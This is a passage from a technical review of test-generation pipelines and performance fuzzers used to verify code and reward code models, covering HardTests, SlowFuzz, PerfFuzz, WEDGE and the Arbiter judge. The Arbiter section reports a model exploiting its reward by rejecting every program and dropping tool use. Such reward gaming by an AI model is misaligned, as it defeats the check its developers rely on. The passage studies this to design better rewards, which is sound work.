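| Stratified | A separate generator aims at each type of answer, such as "yes" and "no" | 10 per type |
| Adversarial | A generator aims at a situation in which a flawed program would fail | 10 per situation |

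For problems whose answers fall into types, such as "yes" and "no", stratified inputs that cover each type replace random ones. Random inputs might nearly all have the answer "no", so a program that always prints "no" would pass.

For the adversarial inputs, the model first describes some flawed programs, such as one that tries every possibility, and then works out which inputs would make them give wrong answers or run out of time. He and colleagues tell it to skip inputs that are merely large, because the random generators already cover those. In one of their examples, a program must repeatedly delete pairs of identical neighbouring characters from a string. A slow program rescans the string after every round of deletions. A random string contains few such pairs, so the program soon stops. A string of doubled letters doesn't expose the problem either, because a program that deletes every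 pair it finds clears it in one round. If the second half of the string mirrors the first, each round may remove only the pair in the middle. A string of 100,000 characters then takes 50,000 rounds and about 2.5 billion steps.

The model also writes a validator, a program that checks whether each input obeys the problem's rules, though it may skip rules that take too long to check. The pipeline then runs up to eight reference solutions written by people. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline keeps the inputs they agree on and uses their shared answers as the expected outputs. A quarter of the problems need a custom comparison, for instance when the answer is a set and order doesn't matter.

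The procedure costs about 23 cents per problem and succeeded on 81.9% of the 32,500 problems that He and colleagues tried. On 6.6% of them, every supposed reference solution was wrong.

Three other pipelines from 2025 also use generator programs but look for demanding inputs in different ways. In CodeContests+, the model writes one generator per problem and about 20 commands that set the type of input and its size, from small to large. If an input breaks a rule, a validator reports this to the model, which then revises the generator. The developer can produce any number of further tests by changing the random seed.

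In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the model an accepted solution and ask it to estimate how the solution's running time grows, then to construct inputs on which slower methods would time out. The instructions list shapes to try for each type of problem, such as chains and stars for trees. (A chain exposed the slow program in the rooted-tree example at the start.) The pipeline makes 80 regular inputs and 20 at the limits of what the problem allows. It runs two reference solutions on each input under the contest's limits, without a separate validator, and keeps the input only if both give the same output.

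Running the reference solutions under the limits prevents good programs from being failed by impossible tests, but it can also discard useful tests. Fu and colleagues checked their two reference solutions against the existing tests, which many slow programs pass. If either solution is slow, it will time out on the most demanding inputs, and the pipeline will discard the tests that would have exposed other slow programs.

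*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of test input: every small input where feasible, large random and extreme inputs, and inputs structured to make slow methods time out. The model also writes three candidate validators. The pipeline tests them on 40 sample inputs, 30 of which break a rule only slightly, and picks the one that best separates valid inputs from invalid ones.

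These methods all rely on guesses about how programs will fail. Two newer methods start from actual programs. *EvolveCoder* (2026) revises a test suite in rounds, based on which candidate programs pass which tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) builds tests from a pool of faulty programs and replaces the all-or-nothing reward with a finer-grained reward that allows for mistakes in the tests.

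### How well the suites separate good programs from bad

He et al. had three models each write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems. To find out which programs actually solved the problems, they used the official tests for problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. For the other problems, they submitted a sample of the programs to Codeforces. The table gives each suite's precision on programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the weakest of the three models.

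| Difficulty | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests, small inputs only | HardTests, with random or stratified inputs | HardTests, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.41% | 92.60% | 88.28% | 94.97% | 95.17% |
| 2 | 75.96% | 63.86% | 44.42% | 53.18% | 94.95% |
| 3 | 53.81% | 39.30% | 29.02% | 62.80% | 70.83% |
| 4 and above | 17.83% | 10.81% | 7.97% | 47.73% | 55.88% |

On the hardest problems, more than four in five of the programs that TACO's tests accepted were bad, so a model training on those tests would earn most of its rewards with bad programs. HardTests cut the share to 44% and had higher recall than TACO at every difficulty level. From the easiest level to the hardest, its recall was 98%, 98%, 75% and 95%, compared with 80%, 81%, 65% and 90% for TACO.

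The published percentages for the hardest level of AtCoder problems are consistent with a total of only 15 good programs, of which TACO accepted 13 and HardTests 14. TACO also accepted 37 bad programs, and HardTests accepted 10. The gap between the suites is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages could easily change with another set of problems.

The last three columns show which inputs raised precision. At difficulty 4 and above, most of the gain came from the random and stratified inputs, which raised precision from 8% to 48%. At difficulty 2 they added only nine points, and the adversarial inputs added another 42. That 42-point gain came entirely from the Codeforces problems, since precision on AtCoder was already about 98% without adversarial inputs. The model wrote ten programs for each problem, presumably often with the same method, so a few problems may account for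 much of the gain. Adversarial inputs also catch wrong answers, so not all of the gain came from catching slow programs.

On programs written by people, HardTests had slightly lower average precision than TACO (79% against 81%) but higher recall (93% against 81%). The HardTests paper attributes the test suite's greater advantage on model-written code to time-limit failures, which were about twice as common among the models' wrong programs as among people's.

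In a smaller comparison, He et al. compared HardTests with SymPrompt, which prompts a model to write tests that cover as many paths through a program as possible. They used 163 programs written by GPT-4o, 36 of which were too slow. HardTests caught all 36, while none of SymPrompt's tests made a brute-force program time out.

#### When large tests reject good programs

One problem in that comparison allows networks of up to 100,000 cities, but SymPrompt's largest test had eight. SymPrompt's tests accepted all four programs, three of which were slow, while HardTests rejected all four, including the good one. The HardTests paper attributes rejecting the good program to a time limit that was too tight for the machines used, and suggests using slightly smaller inputs or processors closer to those of the contest site.

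*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports a more extreme case. On one problem, generated tests reduced the false-positive rate from 5.26% to zero, but the share of correct solutions that passed fell from 100% to 11.76% because the inputs required too much computation for most of them. The pipeline has a time-out filter for such tests. On another problem, the generated tests cut the false-positive rate from 32.91% to zero while 98.28% of the correct solutions still passed.

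#### Comparing the suites on human submissions

Zhou and colleagues tested five suites on 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, to 7,538 problems. The last two columns below show each suite's precision, calculated from its error rates, first for that even mix and then for a harder setting in which only 5% of programs are correct.

| Test suite | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Precision, half good | Precision, 5% good |
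|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 87% | 27% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 89% | 30% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 86% | 25% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 86% | 24% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 96% | 55% |

The same test suite can be precise on easy problems and unreliable on hard ones, where bad programs far outnumber good ones. He and colleagues found that precision falls as problems get harder, and this imbalance probably explains much of the drop. For the same reason, false acceptances do the most damage early in training, when a model rarely solves a problem properly.

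HardTests accepts more incorrect human-written programs than CodeContests does, whereas He et al. found the reverse for model-written code. CodeContests accepts fewer partly because its tests reject too many programs overall, including nearly half of the correct ones. Human-written programs also exceed the time limit less often than model-written ones, so large tests have fewer failures to catch.

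AutoCode is clearly ahead, but some of its lead may come from the model that wrote its tests. AutoCode used o3, which is newer than the GPT-4o used in HardTests. When HardTests replaced GPT-4o with Claude 4 Sonnet in its pipeline, precision on difficulty-4 AtCoder problems rose from 84% to 93%.

Zhou and colleagues also measured what each kind of input contributes, using 720 recent Codeforces problems and 33 model-written programs for each. The full suite accepted 1.3% of the bad programs. Without the inputs designed to cause time-outs, it accepted 1.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. It accepted 1.7% without the exhaustive small inputs and 1.6% without the random and extreme ones. This suggests that the time-out inputs added little to a suite that already had the other two kinds, not that a suite can do without large tests. The random and extreme inputs were also large, and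 some were designed to cause hash collisions, so they would have caught many slow programs on their own.

The evidence for Klear-CodeTest is weaker. Fu and colleagues report that their suite accepted 91.4% of correct programs and rejected 87.8% of incorrect ones, compared with 89.1% and 84.3% for CodeContests. But they counted a program as correct only if it passed every suite, including their own. By that definition, each suite should accept every correct program, so the 91.4% is inconsistent with the procedure they describe. The labels also favour their suite, because any program that fails one of its tests counts as incorrect, even if the test itself is wrong.

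### Effects on training

Better tests should produce better models, and three groups checked this by training the same model with different suites. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own suite, HardTests. They then tested it on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 38.5% before training, 37.0% after training with TACO and 39.4% after training with HardTests, a gain of about one problem over the untrained model. The difference is clearer with ten attempts, when the model solved 59 problems before training, 60 after TACO and 68 after HardTests.

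He and colleagues report only one training run per suite, of at most 100 steps, so chance may account for part of the difference. In a related experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on its own solutions, using ones that passed HardTests, ones that failed, or a random mixture. All three versions got worse on a single attempt. The version trained on the random mixture scored 32.8%, lower than the 34.0% for the version trained on failed solutions, which gives some idea of the noise.

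Wang and colleagues trained a larger model, with 32 billion parameters. Compared with training on the original CodeContests tests, training on the new tests raised LiveCodeBench scores by 0.7 points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The comparison favours the new tests because the training problems were ones on which those tests had accurately separated known correct submissions from known incorrect ones. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, which started at 54.1% and reached 59.1% with their tests and 57.3% with TACO's.

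All three comparisons show gains, but none separates slow programs from incorrect ones, so the models may have learned to write faster programs or only to make fewer mistakes.

Fu et al. also used only 16 randomly chosen tests per problem in training. If a single test in a suite of 100 exposes a slow program, a random draw of 16 will include it 16% of the time. He et al. found that randomly removing 60% of the tests lowered the precision of HardTests by 5.9 points but that of the official contest tests by only 0.6, because many of the official tests catch the same faults. A developer who trims a generated suite to save computing time may therefore remove the few tests that catch slow programs.

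## Fuzzing for worst-case inputs

A fixed test suite catches a slow program only if a person or a model guessed what kind of input slows it down. A performance fuzzer searches for such inputs, guided by how much computation each run takes, so it can find kinds that no one thought to test.

Most performance fuzzers are modified versions of tools that look for crashes, such as AFL and libFuzzer. Those tools alter inputs at random and keep an altered input if it makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached. This coverage rule gives little guidance towards slowness, because a loop that runs a million times executes the same lines as one that runs twice. A performance fuzzer rewards cost as well:

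1. Start with a few ordinary inputs, called seeds.
2. Pick an input from the collection and mutate it, for example by flipping bits, deleting bytes or pasting in part of another input.
3. Run the program on the result and count the steps it takes.
4. Add the new input to the collection if it cost more than earlier ones, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

The tester also caps the length of the inputs. Without a cap, the fuzzer could raise the cost just by making them longer.

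Petsios and colleagues illustrate the loop with the quicksort from the first section, whose worst case is an already sorted list. Sorting the list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 executes 37 lines of code. If a mutation changes the 8 to a 1, the list is closer to sorted, and the count rises to 52. The fuzzer keeps the new list and continues mutating it until it reaches a fully sorted one.

This can help a lot with the rooted-tree program from the first section, which is slowest when the tree is a single chain, a shape random tests almost never produce. Suppose a fuzzer starts with a tree of 100 nodes, each mutation gives a random node a random new parent, and the fuzzer keeps the new tree if the program takes more steps. Until the tree is a chain, moving another leaf below the deepest node always adds steps, and a random mutation makes that change about once in 10,000 tries. The program never takes more than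 4,950 steps, so the search needs at most about 50 million mutations on average, and probably far fewer because many other changes also help.

Worst-case inputs are harder for a fuzzer to find in hash tables. A key that almost collides with another takes no longer to process than any other key, so the fuzzer has to find each collision by chance.

### Total cost and cost per location

SlowFuzz, a tool built by Petsios and colleagues, searches for inputs that maximise the number of steps in a run. It counts steps instead of seconds because running times vary too much to show small increases. After a million rounds of mutation on 64-byte lists, it found inputs that made the simple quicksort 5.12 times slower and insertion sort 41.59 times slower than the fastest inputs seen during the search. Both results were about 85% of the theoretical worst case.

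The quicksort figure is small mainly because the lists were short. With 64 elements, n²/2 is only about five times n log₂ n, but with 100,000 elements it is about 3,000 times n log₂ n. So a modest slowdown on a small input can signal a serious failure on a large one. SlowFuzz also found inputs that slowed Apple's and OpenBSD's sorting routines by a factor of about 3.3, GNU's by 26% and NetBSD's by 9%.

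SlowFuzz was tested on bzip2, a widely used compression program. It found a compressed file of at most 250 bytes that took about 0.2 seconds to unpack instead of 0.0006, a slowdown of roughly 300 times. Fuzzing guided only by coverage never found a file that took more than 0.0008 seconds. SlowFuzz did no better for the first hour, so a one-hour test would have missed the problem. Then a mutation changed a byte in the file's header that switches on an obsolete feature, and within six minutes the unpacking time had reached 0.1 seconds.

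SlowFuzz was slower or less successful on other targets. It started with 64 keys for PHP's hash table, 8 of which collided, and needed about 40 hours on one processor to reach 20 collisions. It also searched for texts that would slow down 25 regular expressions from web firewalls, the kind of pattern that caused Cloudflare's outage, and found slowdowns of only 8% to 25%. The experiment can't show whether those patterns were fairly safe or the search missed the dangerous texts.

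A search that looks only at the total number of steps a program takes can also get stuck at a local maximum, an input that no single mutation makes slower even though much slower inputs exist. *PerfFuzz* (Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues, 2018) describes an example in a small program that counts the words in a text, storing them in a hash table with 1,001 buckets. One mutation replaces the space between "brown" and "fox" with an underscore, and the combined word falls into the same bucket as "dog". This collision brings the input closer to the program's worst case, in which many words share a bucket. But the text now has one word fewer, so the program takes fewer steps in total, and a fuzzer that looks only at that total discards the mutation.

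PerfFuzz keeps this input because it counts separately how often the program makes each jump from one block of code to another. It stores the highest count so far for each jump and keeps any input that exceeds one of them, even if the run as a whole was shorter. In the example, the input set a new high because the code that steps past another word in a bucket ran for the first time. Once several words share a bucket, the program's total work also rises quickly. In 19 of 20 one-hour fuzzing runs with 60-byte texts, PerfFuzz produced a text that put several different words in one bucket and then repeatedly used a one-letter word from the same bucket, so that the program searched the whole bucket each time.

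Lemieux and colleagues compared PerfFuzz with SlowFuzz on four C libraries that read PNG images, JPEG images, compressed data and XML documents. They limited files to 500 bytes and ran each tool for six hours, 20 times per library. PerfFuzz's inputs made the program execute its busiest branch 5 to 69 times more often than SlowFuzz's did. Their total paths were also 1.9 to 24.7 times longer, even though SlowFuzz is designed to maximise total path length and tried 1.7 to 17.7 times as many inputs.

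Lemieux and colleagues believe that PerfFuzz outperforms SlowFuzz because it escapes local maxima, but acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. PerfFuzz also makes thousands of mutants from each input it picks, while SlowFuzz makes one. SlowFuzz groups its counts into eight ranges, the highest of which covers everything from 128 upwards, so it treats a loop that ran 200 times the same as one that ran 200,000 times. In the PNG library, PerfFuzz found an input that ran one loop about two million times. Some of its lead may therefore come from more precise counting.

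The comparison with plain AFL is less clear, because Lemieux and colleagues report the improvement on the busiest branch as 2 to 39 times in their introduction but 2 to 18 times in their results.

PerfFuzz also uncovered what looks like a real inefficiency in the XML library libxml2. On one 500-byte input, a loop that copies text ran 226,512 times, close to 500². The input was not well-formed XML, and the library kept printing the text around each error it found. Whether this counts as a witness input depends on what the program is for. The slowdown matters for a web server, which has to handle malformed documents. But if a contest program is guaranteed well-formed input, a verifier would be wrong to fail it on such a file.

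### Solving for an input

Random mutation also has trouble with exact conditions. If a program is slow only when a four-byte number has one particular value, a random change to those bytes has about one chance in four billion of hitting it, and wrong guesses don't help find the right value.

Symbolic execution handles such conditions by treating the input values as unknowns. The tool follows a path through the program, collects the conditions that the input must meet to stay on that path, and uses a constraint solver to find values that satisfy them. *Badger* (Noller, Kersten and Păsăreanu, 2018) gives the example of an insertion sort of three numbers. One path requires the second number to be at least as large as the first and larger than the third, and the solver returns 1, 1, 0. This input raises the number of jumps from 7 to 10.

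Symbolic execution is hard to scale because the number of paths through a program can grow very quickly. Insertion sort has a separate path for every possible ordering of its input, so three numbers give 6 paths and ten give 3.6 million. Badger therefore runs a fuzzer and a symbolic executor side by side. The fuzzer passes the inputs that use the most resources to the symbolic executor, which explores a few steps away from their paths and sends back any input that uses more resources or reaches new code.

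Noller and colleagues tested Badger on Java programs in five-hour runs, mostly repeating each experiment five or ten times. Their main baseline was Badger's own fuzzer running alone, which works much like SlowFuzz. On an insertion sort of 64 numbers, Badger's final slowdown was 19.35 times and the fuzzer's was 18.73, but Badger reached the fuzzer's final score in 61 minutes, while the fuzzer took 219. On quicksort the two were practically equal. On a hash table, the fuzzer's best run found 39 of a possible 63 collisions, and Badger's best run found 31.

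Badger did much better on an image processor from the STAC programme, where certain pixel values determine how many times a loop runs. It built a two-by-two-pixel JPEG that slowed the program by a factor of 40.11, the theoretical maximum, and clearly beat the fuzzer. Solving for a value should help most in cases like this. All the comparisons somewhat favour Badger, because it used two processes while the fuzzer running alone used one.

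The same loop can search for inputs that exhaust memory. Badger can search for inputs that increase a program's peak memory use, and PerfFuzz could count the bytes a program allocates at each point in its code. But Noller and colleagues evaluated Badger only by counting jumps and, for one program, by using a custom measure, and Lemieux and colleagues tested PerfFuzz only on execution counts. Their results are therefore little evidence of how well either tool would find memory failures.

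### Patterns that extend to any size

All these searches use small inputs, partly because each run is fast and partly because there are fewer bytes to get right. But a failure that depends on scale may not appear at 500 bytes. *Singularity* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by searching for a rule that generates bad inputs of any size, rather than for a single bad input.

The simplest rule for generating worst-case inputs has a starting value and an operation that makes it larger. Wei and colleagues give the example of a quicksort that uses the middle element as its pivot. In its worst case, the smallest number is in the middle of the original list and of the list that remains after each round. The rule starts with the list 0. Each step adds the list's current length to the end and that length plus one to the front. This gives 2, 0, 1, then 4, 2, 0, 1, 3, and so on up to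 whatever length the tester wants.

Singularity finds such rules by genetic programming, a search that evolves small programs. It starts with random rules, runs the target program on the inputs they generate, and combines parts of the rules whose inputs make the program use the most resources. In the quicksort example, combining a rule that adds numbers only at the front with one that adds them only at the end can produce a rule that does both. The score penalises long and complicated rules, because the worst cases of most programs follow a simple pattern.

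Wei and colleagues gave the tool three hours on each of 17 textbook algorithms whose best and worst cases differ. It found inputs with the expected worst-case growth for 16 of them. To check this, they generated inputs of increasing size and tested whether the measured resource use followed the theoretical curve. The tool failed on an algorithm for matching pairs in a graph because its graph-building operations could not express the worst-case pattern.

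Wei and colleagues also compared Singularity with WISE, an older tool based on symbolic execution. At size 30, WISE produced inputs for 8 of 9 programs that were about as slow to process as Singularity's. At size 1,000, it produced inputs for only 3 programs within three hours, while Singularity produced them for all 9. Against SlowFuzz, on 27 programs with two hours per run, Singularity's advantage grew as input size rose from 64 bytes to 2 kilobytes, although the tools were nearly equal on about half the programs. The comparison left out bzip2, SlowFuzz's best result, because its slowdown depends on particular header bits and not on a pattern that can grow. Searching for patterns is a poor way to find that kind of failure.

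Singularity found five previously unknown performance bugs in three popular Java libraries, and the developers confirmed all of them. The worst was in JGraphT, a graph algorithm library. One of its routines should take at most on the order of n³ steps for n nodes, but Singularity found graphs on which it took n⁵. Ignoring constant factors, at 100 million steps per second, a graph of 100 nodes would take 100 seconds instead of a hundredth of a second. Two of the other bugs were in Vavr, a library of data collections. Its developers responded by adding a warning about the quadratic running time to the documentation.

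The results on STAC show the method's limits. Wei and colleagues chose ten of the programme's challenges in which a malicious pattern could exploit the flaw, and Singularity found a successful attack in eight. In one of the other two, a text analyser, the attacker could send 400 kilobytes, but Singularity tested its rules on one-kilobyte inputs, and the rules that did best at that size were not the best at 400 kilobytes. In the other, an airline scheduler, a single run on one kilobyte could take more than three minutes. At that rate, a three-hour search allows about 60 runs, whereas PerfFuzz managed 20 million an hour on the word counter.

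### Libraries and input formats

SlowFuzz and PerfFuzz treat an input as a string of bytes. To test a library function with either tool, a programmer must first write a harness, a short program that converts those bytes into the arguments the function expects. Writing harnesses by hand would be impractical for the roughly 400,000 Java methods on which Blair and colleagues ran HotFuzz. Their tool reads each method's declaration, automatically builds suitable objects, and evolves those objects instead of bytes.

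The search ran on a cluster of six servers with 64 processors. After HotFuzz's repeat run, 158 witnesses remained, 26 in Java's standard library and 132 across 47 of the 100 add-on libraries. As a baseline, Blair and colleagues also started the search from empty values, such as zero or blank text, and found fewer witnesses than with small random values.

Testing each method separately makes this breadth possible, but it weakens the evidence about whole programs, because a program may never pass a method the kind of object that makes that method slow. HotFuzz also discards any input that makes a method report an error, assuming the input was malformed. This filters out invalid tests, but it could also hide slow error handling like the case PerfFuzz exposed in the XML library.

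Random changes to bytes waste most of the search when the input is text in a structured format. In *Understanding and Detecting Performance Bugs in Markdown Compilers*, Li, Liu and Meng built a fuzzer for one such format, Markdown. Markdown is a simple notation for formatted text that uses, for example, a pair of asterisks to mark emphasis, and a Markdown compiler converts it into a web page. Many of these compilers backtrack, as regular-expression engines do. When they reach an opening mark, they search ahead for the closing one, and if they don't find it, they go back and treat the opening mark as plain text. A text with many opening marks and no closing ones can make them repeat that search for every mark.

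The fuzzer MdPerfFuzz parses each input into a tree of Markdown elements and mutates the tree, which preserves useful structures. It reports a run as a bug if the amount of computation is a statistical outlier, and it merges reports whose execution traces are nearly the same. It found seven new bugs in two Markdown compilers written in C or C++, more than earlier fuzzers did.

Li and colleagues found 209 of their 216 new bugs in a second step. They condensed the fuzzer's outputs into 45 patterns and tried them on other compilers and on applications that use Markdown, including ones in languages the fuzzer could not handle. The same texts exposed bugs in different compilers because the developers had made the same mistakes. Fuzzing one program thoroughly can therefore supply tests for others that do the same job, at least when they use the same method.

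Before this work, automated tools had contributed little to finding these bugs. The three researchers collected 49 known performance bugs from the Markdown specification and four compilers, and people had found 44 of them by manual analysis or testing.

### Combining fuzzers with language models

A language model can often read a program and recognise a condition that would make it slow, such as a list reaching a sorting routine in reverse order. It has more difficulty finding an input to the whole program that would produce that condition deep in the code. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WEDGE, a tool that uses a model to identify such conditions and a fuzzer to search for inputs that produce them.

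WEDGE first runs the program on existing tests and picks two inputs that look similar but take very different amounts of computation. The model receives both, along with counts of how often each line ran. It describes conditions that seem to cause the slowness, turns them into checks in code, and inserts the checks into the program. AFL++, a newer version of AFL, then runs its usual coverage-guided search for inputs. An input that meets one of the conditions makes the program enter a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input. The model also writes the mutation routine, to make most mutated inputs follow the problem's format.

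One of their examples is a contest problem in which a program is given three whole numbers a, b and c and must determine whether ax + by = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. A slow program tries up to 10,000 values each for x and y, or 100 million pairs. Every input consists of three numbers, so a tester cannot make the problem harder by supplying a longer one. The program stops early if it finds a solution, so its running time depends on how the three numbers are related. The model wrote conditions on a, b and c that prevent the program from stopping early.

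Yang and colleagues evaluated the method on 33,020 C++ solutions to 154 CodeContests problems, which they selected because the solutions varied widely in how much computation they needed. They allowed one hour for each solution they fuzzed. The table compares the number of instructions the programs executed on each method's tests with the number on the original CodeContests tests.

| Method | Mean slowdown | Median slowdown |
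|---|---|---|
| WEDGE | 363× | 1.65× |
| WEDGE without the inserted checks | 159× | 1.13× |
| WEDGE with AFL++'s own mutations | 12× | 0.99× |
| AFL++ alone | 30× | 0.99× |
| A model writes a test generator directly | 275× | 1.52× |
| EvalPerf, which enlarges inputs step by step | 146× | 1.63× |

The median program took only 1.65 times as many instructions on WEDGE's tests, hardly more than on EvalPerf's, so large inputs did nearly as well for most programs. The mean of 363 must come from a minority of programs with enormous slowdowns. For example, if one program in a hundred slowed down by a factor of 36,000 and the rest barely changed, the mean would be about 360. That minority matters most for a verifier, because a good program that takes 1.65 times as long usually still passes. But neither figure measures how many programs exceeded their time limit.

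The custom mutations made the largest difference. Without them, the median program ran no slower on the fuzzer's inputs than on the original tests, probably because AFL++'s own mutations produce mostly invalid inputs. AFL++ is also a weak baseline for finding slow inputs because it is guided by code coverage rather than by how much work the program does. Its result therefore does not show how PerfFuzz or SlowFuzz would have done in the same hour.

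Better tests can reveal improvements as well as failures. Yang and colleagues used WEDGE's tests to re-evaluate three models that other researchers had trained to speed up programs. On the original tests, one model appeared to speed programs up by an average of 1.21 times, with 4.4% of programs improving by at least 10%. On WEDGE's tests, the figures were 3.01 times and 30.4%. Another model's average rose only from 1.98 to 1.99 times. A code reward based on the original tests would have given the first model almost no credit for real gains.

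Fuzzing is still weak on large inputs. WEDGE's typical slowdown was about 3 times on problems whose inputs fit into a kilobyte, but only 1.5 times overall. By default, AFL++ does not mutate inputs larger than one megabyte, and a list of 200,000 six-digit numbers takes 1.4 megabytes. Yang and colleagues raised the cap to ten megabytes, but this doesn't make large files easier to search.

*TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of a fuzzer to improve the tests in rounds. It studies programs that models have translated between C++, Java and Python. For each problem, GPT-4o writes nine short generator programs, and running each of them three times gives up to 27 candidate inputs. The pipeline keeps an input if trusted versions of the program in all three languages run without error and produce the same output. From these inputs, it picks the five that take the most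 time and the five that take the most memory. It then shows the model two of the best generators, with measurements of the inputs they produced, and asks for more demanding ones. The process ends after five rounds, or earlier if the selection stops changing.

The resulting tests took 8.9 times as long as the original ones on average, 0.80 seconds instead of 0.09, and used 3.4 times as much memory. They exposed some large differences. For example, two Python translations of a greatest-common-divisor routine both took 0.02 seconds on small tests, but on a pair of numbers above two billion, one still took 0.02 seconds and the other took 11.2.

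Gong and colleagues tested 28 models and found that 23.5% of the correct code translations needed more than twice the time or memory of the best translation for the same task. That share would probably be lower for ordinary code, because the study kept only tasks on which translations differed noticeably in resource use. Most of the inefficient translations they examined used a poor choice of data structure or library function. Only 3.4% used an algorithm whose resource use grows faster than the original's, which is the kind of fault most likely to cause failures that appear only at scale.

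The pipeline may also miss such faults, because it chooses tests by how long the trusted programs take to run on them. An input that takes a good program a long time is usually just a large one. In the rooted-tree problem, a good program takes the same time on a chain as on any other tree of that size, so this rule doesn't favor the chain that would expose the slow program. WEDGE and the other fuzzers measure the program under test, which makes them better at finding its weaknesses but requires a new search for each program.

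### When the search finds nothing

If a fuzzer finds a valid input that pushes a program past its resource limit, the verifier can reject the program, and anyone can confirm the verdict by running that input again. If the fuzzer finds no such input, the program may be safe or the search may have missed one. Lemieux and colleagues note that PerfFuzz is not guaranteed to find every heavily executed location in a program, or the worst case for the locations it does find.

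Repeating a search helps if it can generate an input that triggers the failure. In another experiment, SlowFuzz generated regular expressions of up to ten characters and had a 45% chance per session of finding at least one with exponential matching time. Five independent sessions would raise the chance to 95%. But repetition doesn't help if every input that triggers the failure is longer than the length cap, or if the tool cannot express the pattern, as happened with Singularity's graph-matching algorithm. A tester who sees only failed searches cannot tell whether the tool could ever have found a failure, so there is no general way to turn hours of fuzzing into a probability that the program is safe.

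The compute that fuzzing requires also limits how a developer can use it in training. Checking a group of sixteen programs against the fixed tests of He and colleagues takes about 80 seconds. At WEDGE's budget of an hour per program, fuzzing the same group would take sixteen hours, in addition to the model's own computation. The searches can run in parallel, but the total compute stays the same.

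A developer can save computation by fuzzing a sample of programs in advance and storing the worst inputs as ordinary tests. Yang and colleagues published WEDGE's tests as a benchmark, PerfForge, which contains the ten inputs that require the most computation for each program. Stored inputs catch a new program only if it is slow in the same way as one already fuzzed. Inputs carried over well between the Markdown compilers because the compilers shared weaknesses, but the two versions of Perl that Crosby and Wallach attacked had different weaknesses, so strings that slowed one were harmless to the other. A model's programs change during training, so a developer who relies on stored tests would have to repeat the search periodically on the latest programs.

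## Language models that judge code and search for failing inputs

A fuzzer has to try millions of inputs because it chooses them without analyzing what the program does. A programmer who sees that a program compares every pair of items can test it on a long list first, and a language model can often do the same. Some model-based verifiers return only a verdict, such as "too slow". Others also supply a witness, an input meant to trigger the failure. Anyone can check a witness by running the program on it, whereas checking a verdict alone requires judging the program again.

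### Judging complexity by reading

Fang, He and colleagues (2026), in *CodeWalk*, tested whether models can work out a program's time complexity from its code. They took 277 Python programs with known complexity classes and chained up to ten of them together, feeding each program's output into the next. The model had to name the class of the whole chain. Fang and colleagues kept only chains whose class differed from that of their slowest part, because otherwise a model could find the slowest part and ignore the rest. For example, if a linear function reduces a list of n numbers to a short summary and a quadratic function then processes that summary, the whole chain is linear because the quadratic function's input is so short.

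Across this task and three others, such as repairing several bugs at once, every frontier model became less accurate as the number of combined pieces grew. This is a concern for judging real software, where the resources one function uses often depend on how much data another passes to it. Identifying the right complexity class also isn't enough to determine whether a program meets its resource limit. For example, Apache's quadratic routine for joining header fields was harmless once the server accepted only 100 fields.

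*CoRe-Code* (2026) describes a reward based on the code's predicted complexity class. One model writes a plan and another turns it into code. A predictor then uses the problem, the plan and the code to assign a probability to each complexity class. The reward for the plan is the probability of the most likely class, multiplied by one minus a penalty score for that class.

Suppose the cost score is 0.2 for linear programs and 0.5 for quadratic ones. A program that the predictor rates 90% likely to be linear gets a reward of 0.72, and one rated 90% likely to be quadratic gets 0.45. But a program rated only 50% likely to be linear gets 0.40, less than the one rated 90% likely to be quadratic. The reward can therefore be higher for slow code that is easy to read than for fast code that is hard to read. The calculation also never runs the program, unlike methods that infer the class from measured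 running times, so code that only looks fast gets the same reward as code that is fast.

### How Arbiter backs its rejections

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model that searches for an input on which a program fails before it rejects the program. Arbiter receives a contest problem's statement and one program's source code. It can run Python and shell commands in a sandbox to compile and time the program and to compare the program's answers with those of a simple solver that Arbiter writes. It has no access to the official tests, the reference solution, or the input validator.

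Arbiter finishes by submitting a verdict and a short explanation. The verdict is either "accepted" or one of five kinds of failure, such as exceeding the time limit. If Arbiter rejects a program that compiles, it also submits a short Python generator that prints one input.

An external judge runs the generator and passes the input to the validator. If the input is legal, the judge runs the reference solution and the program under test on it. The witness succeeds if the program gives a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds its time or memory limit. The judge also runs the program on the official tests to determine the correct verdict. Arbiter doesn't see these results during its review, but they determine its reward in training.

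#### Rewarding verdicts alone

In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were bad, the model could be right 85% of the time by rejecting everything. The training reward rose, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to less than one, and by the end the model used no tools in more than 70% of its reviews.

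Training on equal numbers of good and bad programs would remove this shortcut. But a lucky guess would still earn the same reward as a verdict based on testing, so the reward would not favour testing. The final reward is mostly for producing a working witness.

| What the judge confirms | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program is bad, as Arbiter said | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input obeys the problem's rules | 0.10 |
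| The program fails on the input | 0.75 |
| Arbiter named the right kind of failure | 0.05 |
| The program is good, as Arbiter said | 1.00 |

An unsupported rejection now earns a reward of only 0.05. The small rewards for a working generator and a legal input let the model learn before it can break many programs. If Arbiter breaks a program that the official tests accept, it earns an extra 0.10, so a proven failure is worth more than agreement with the tests.

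#### Results

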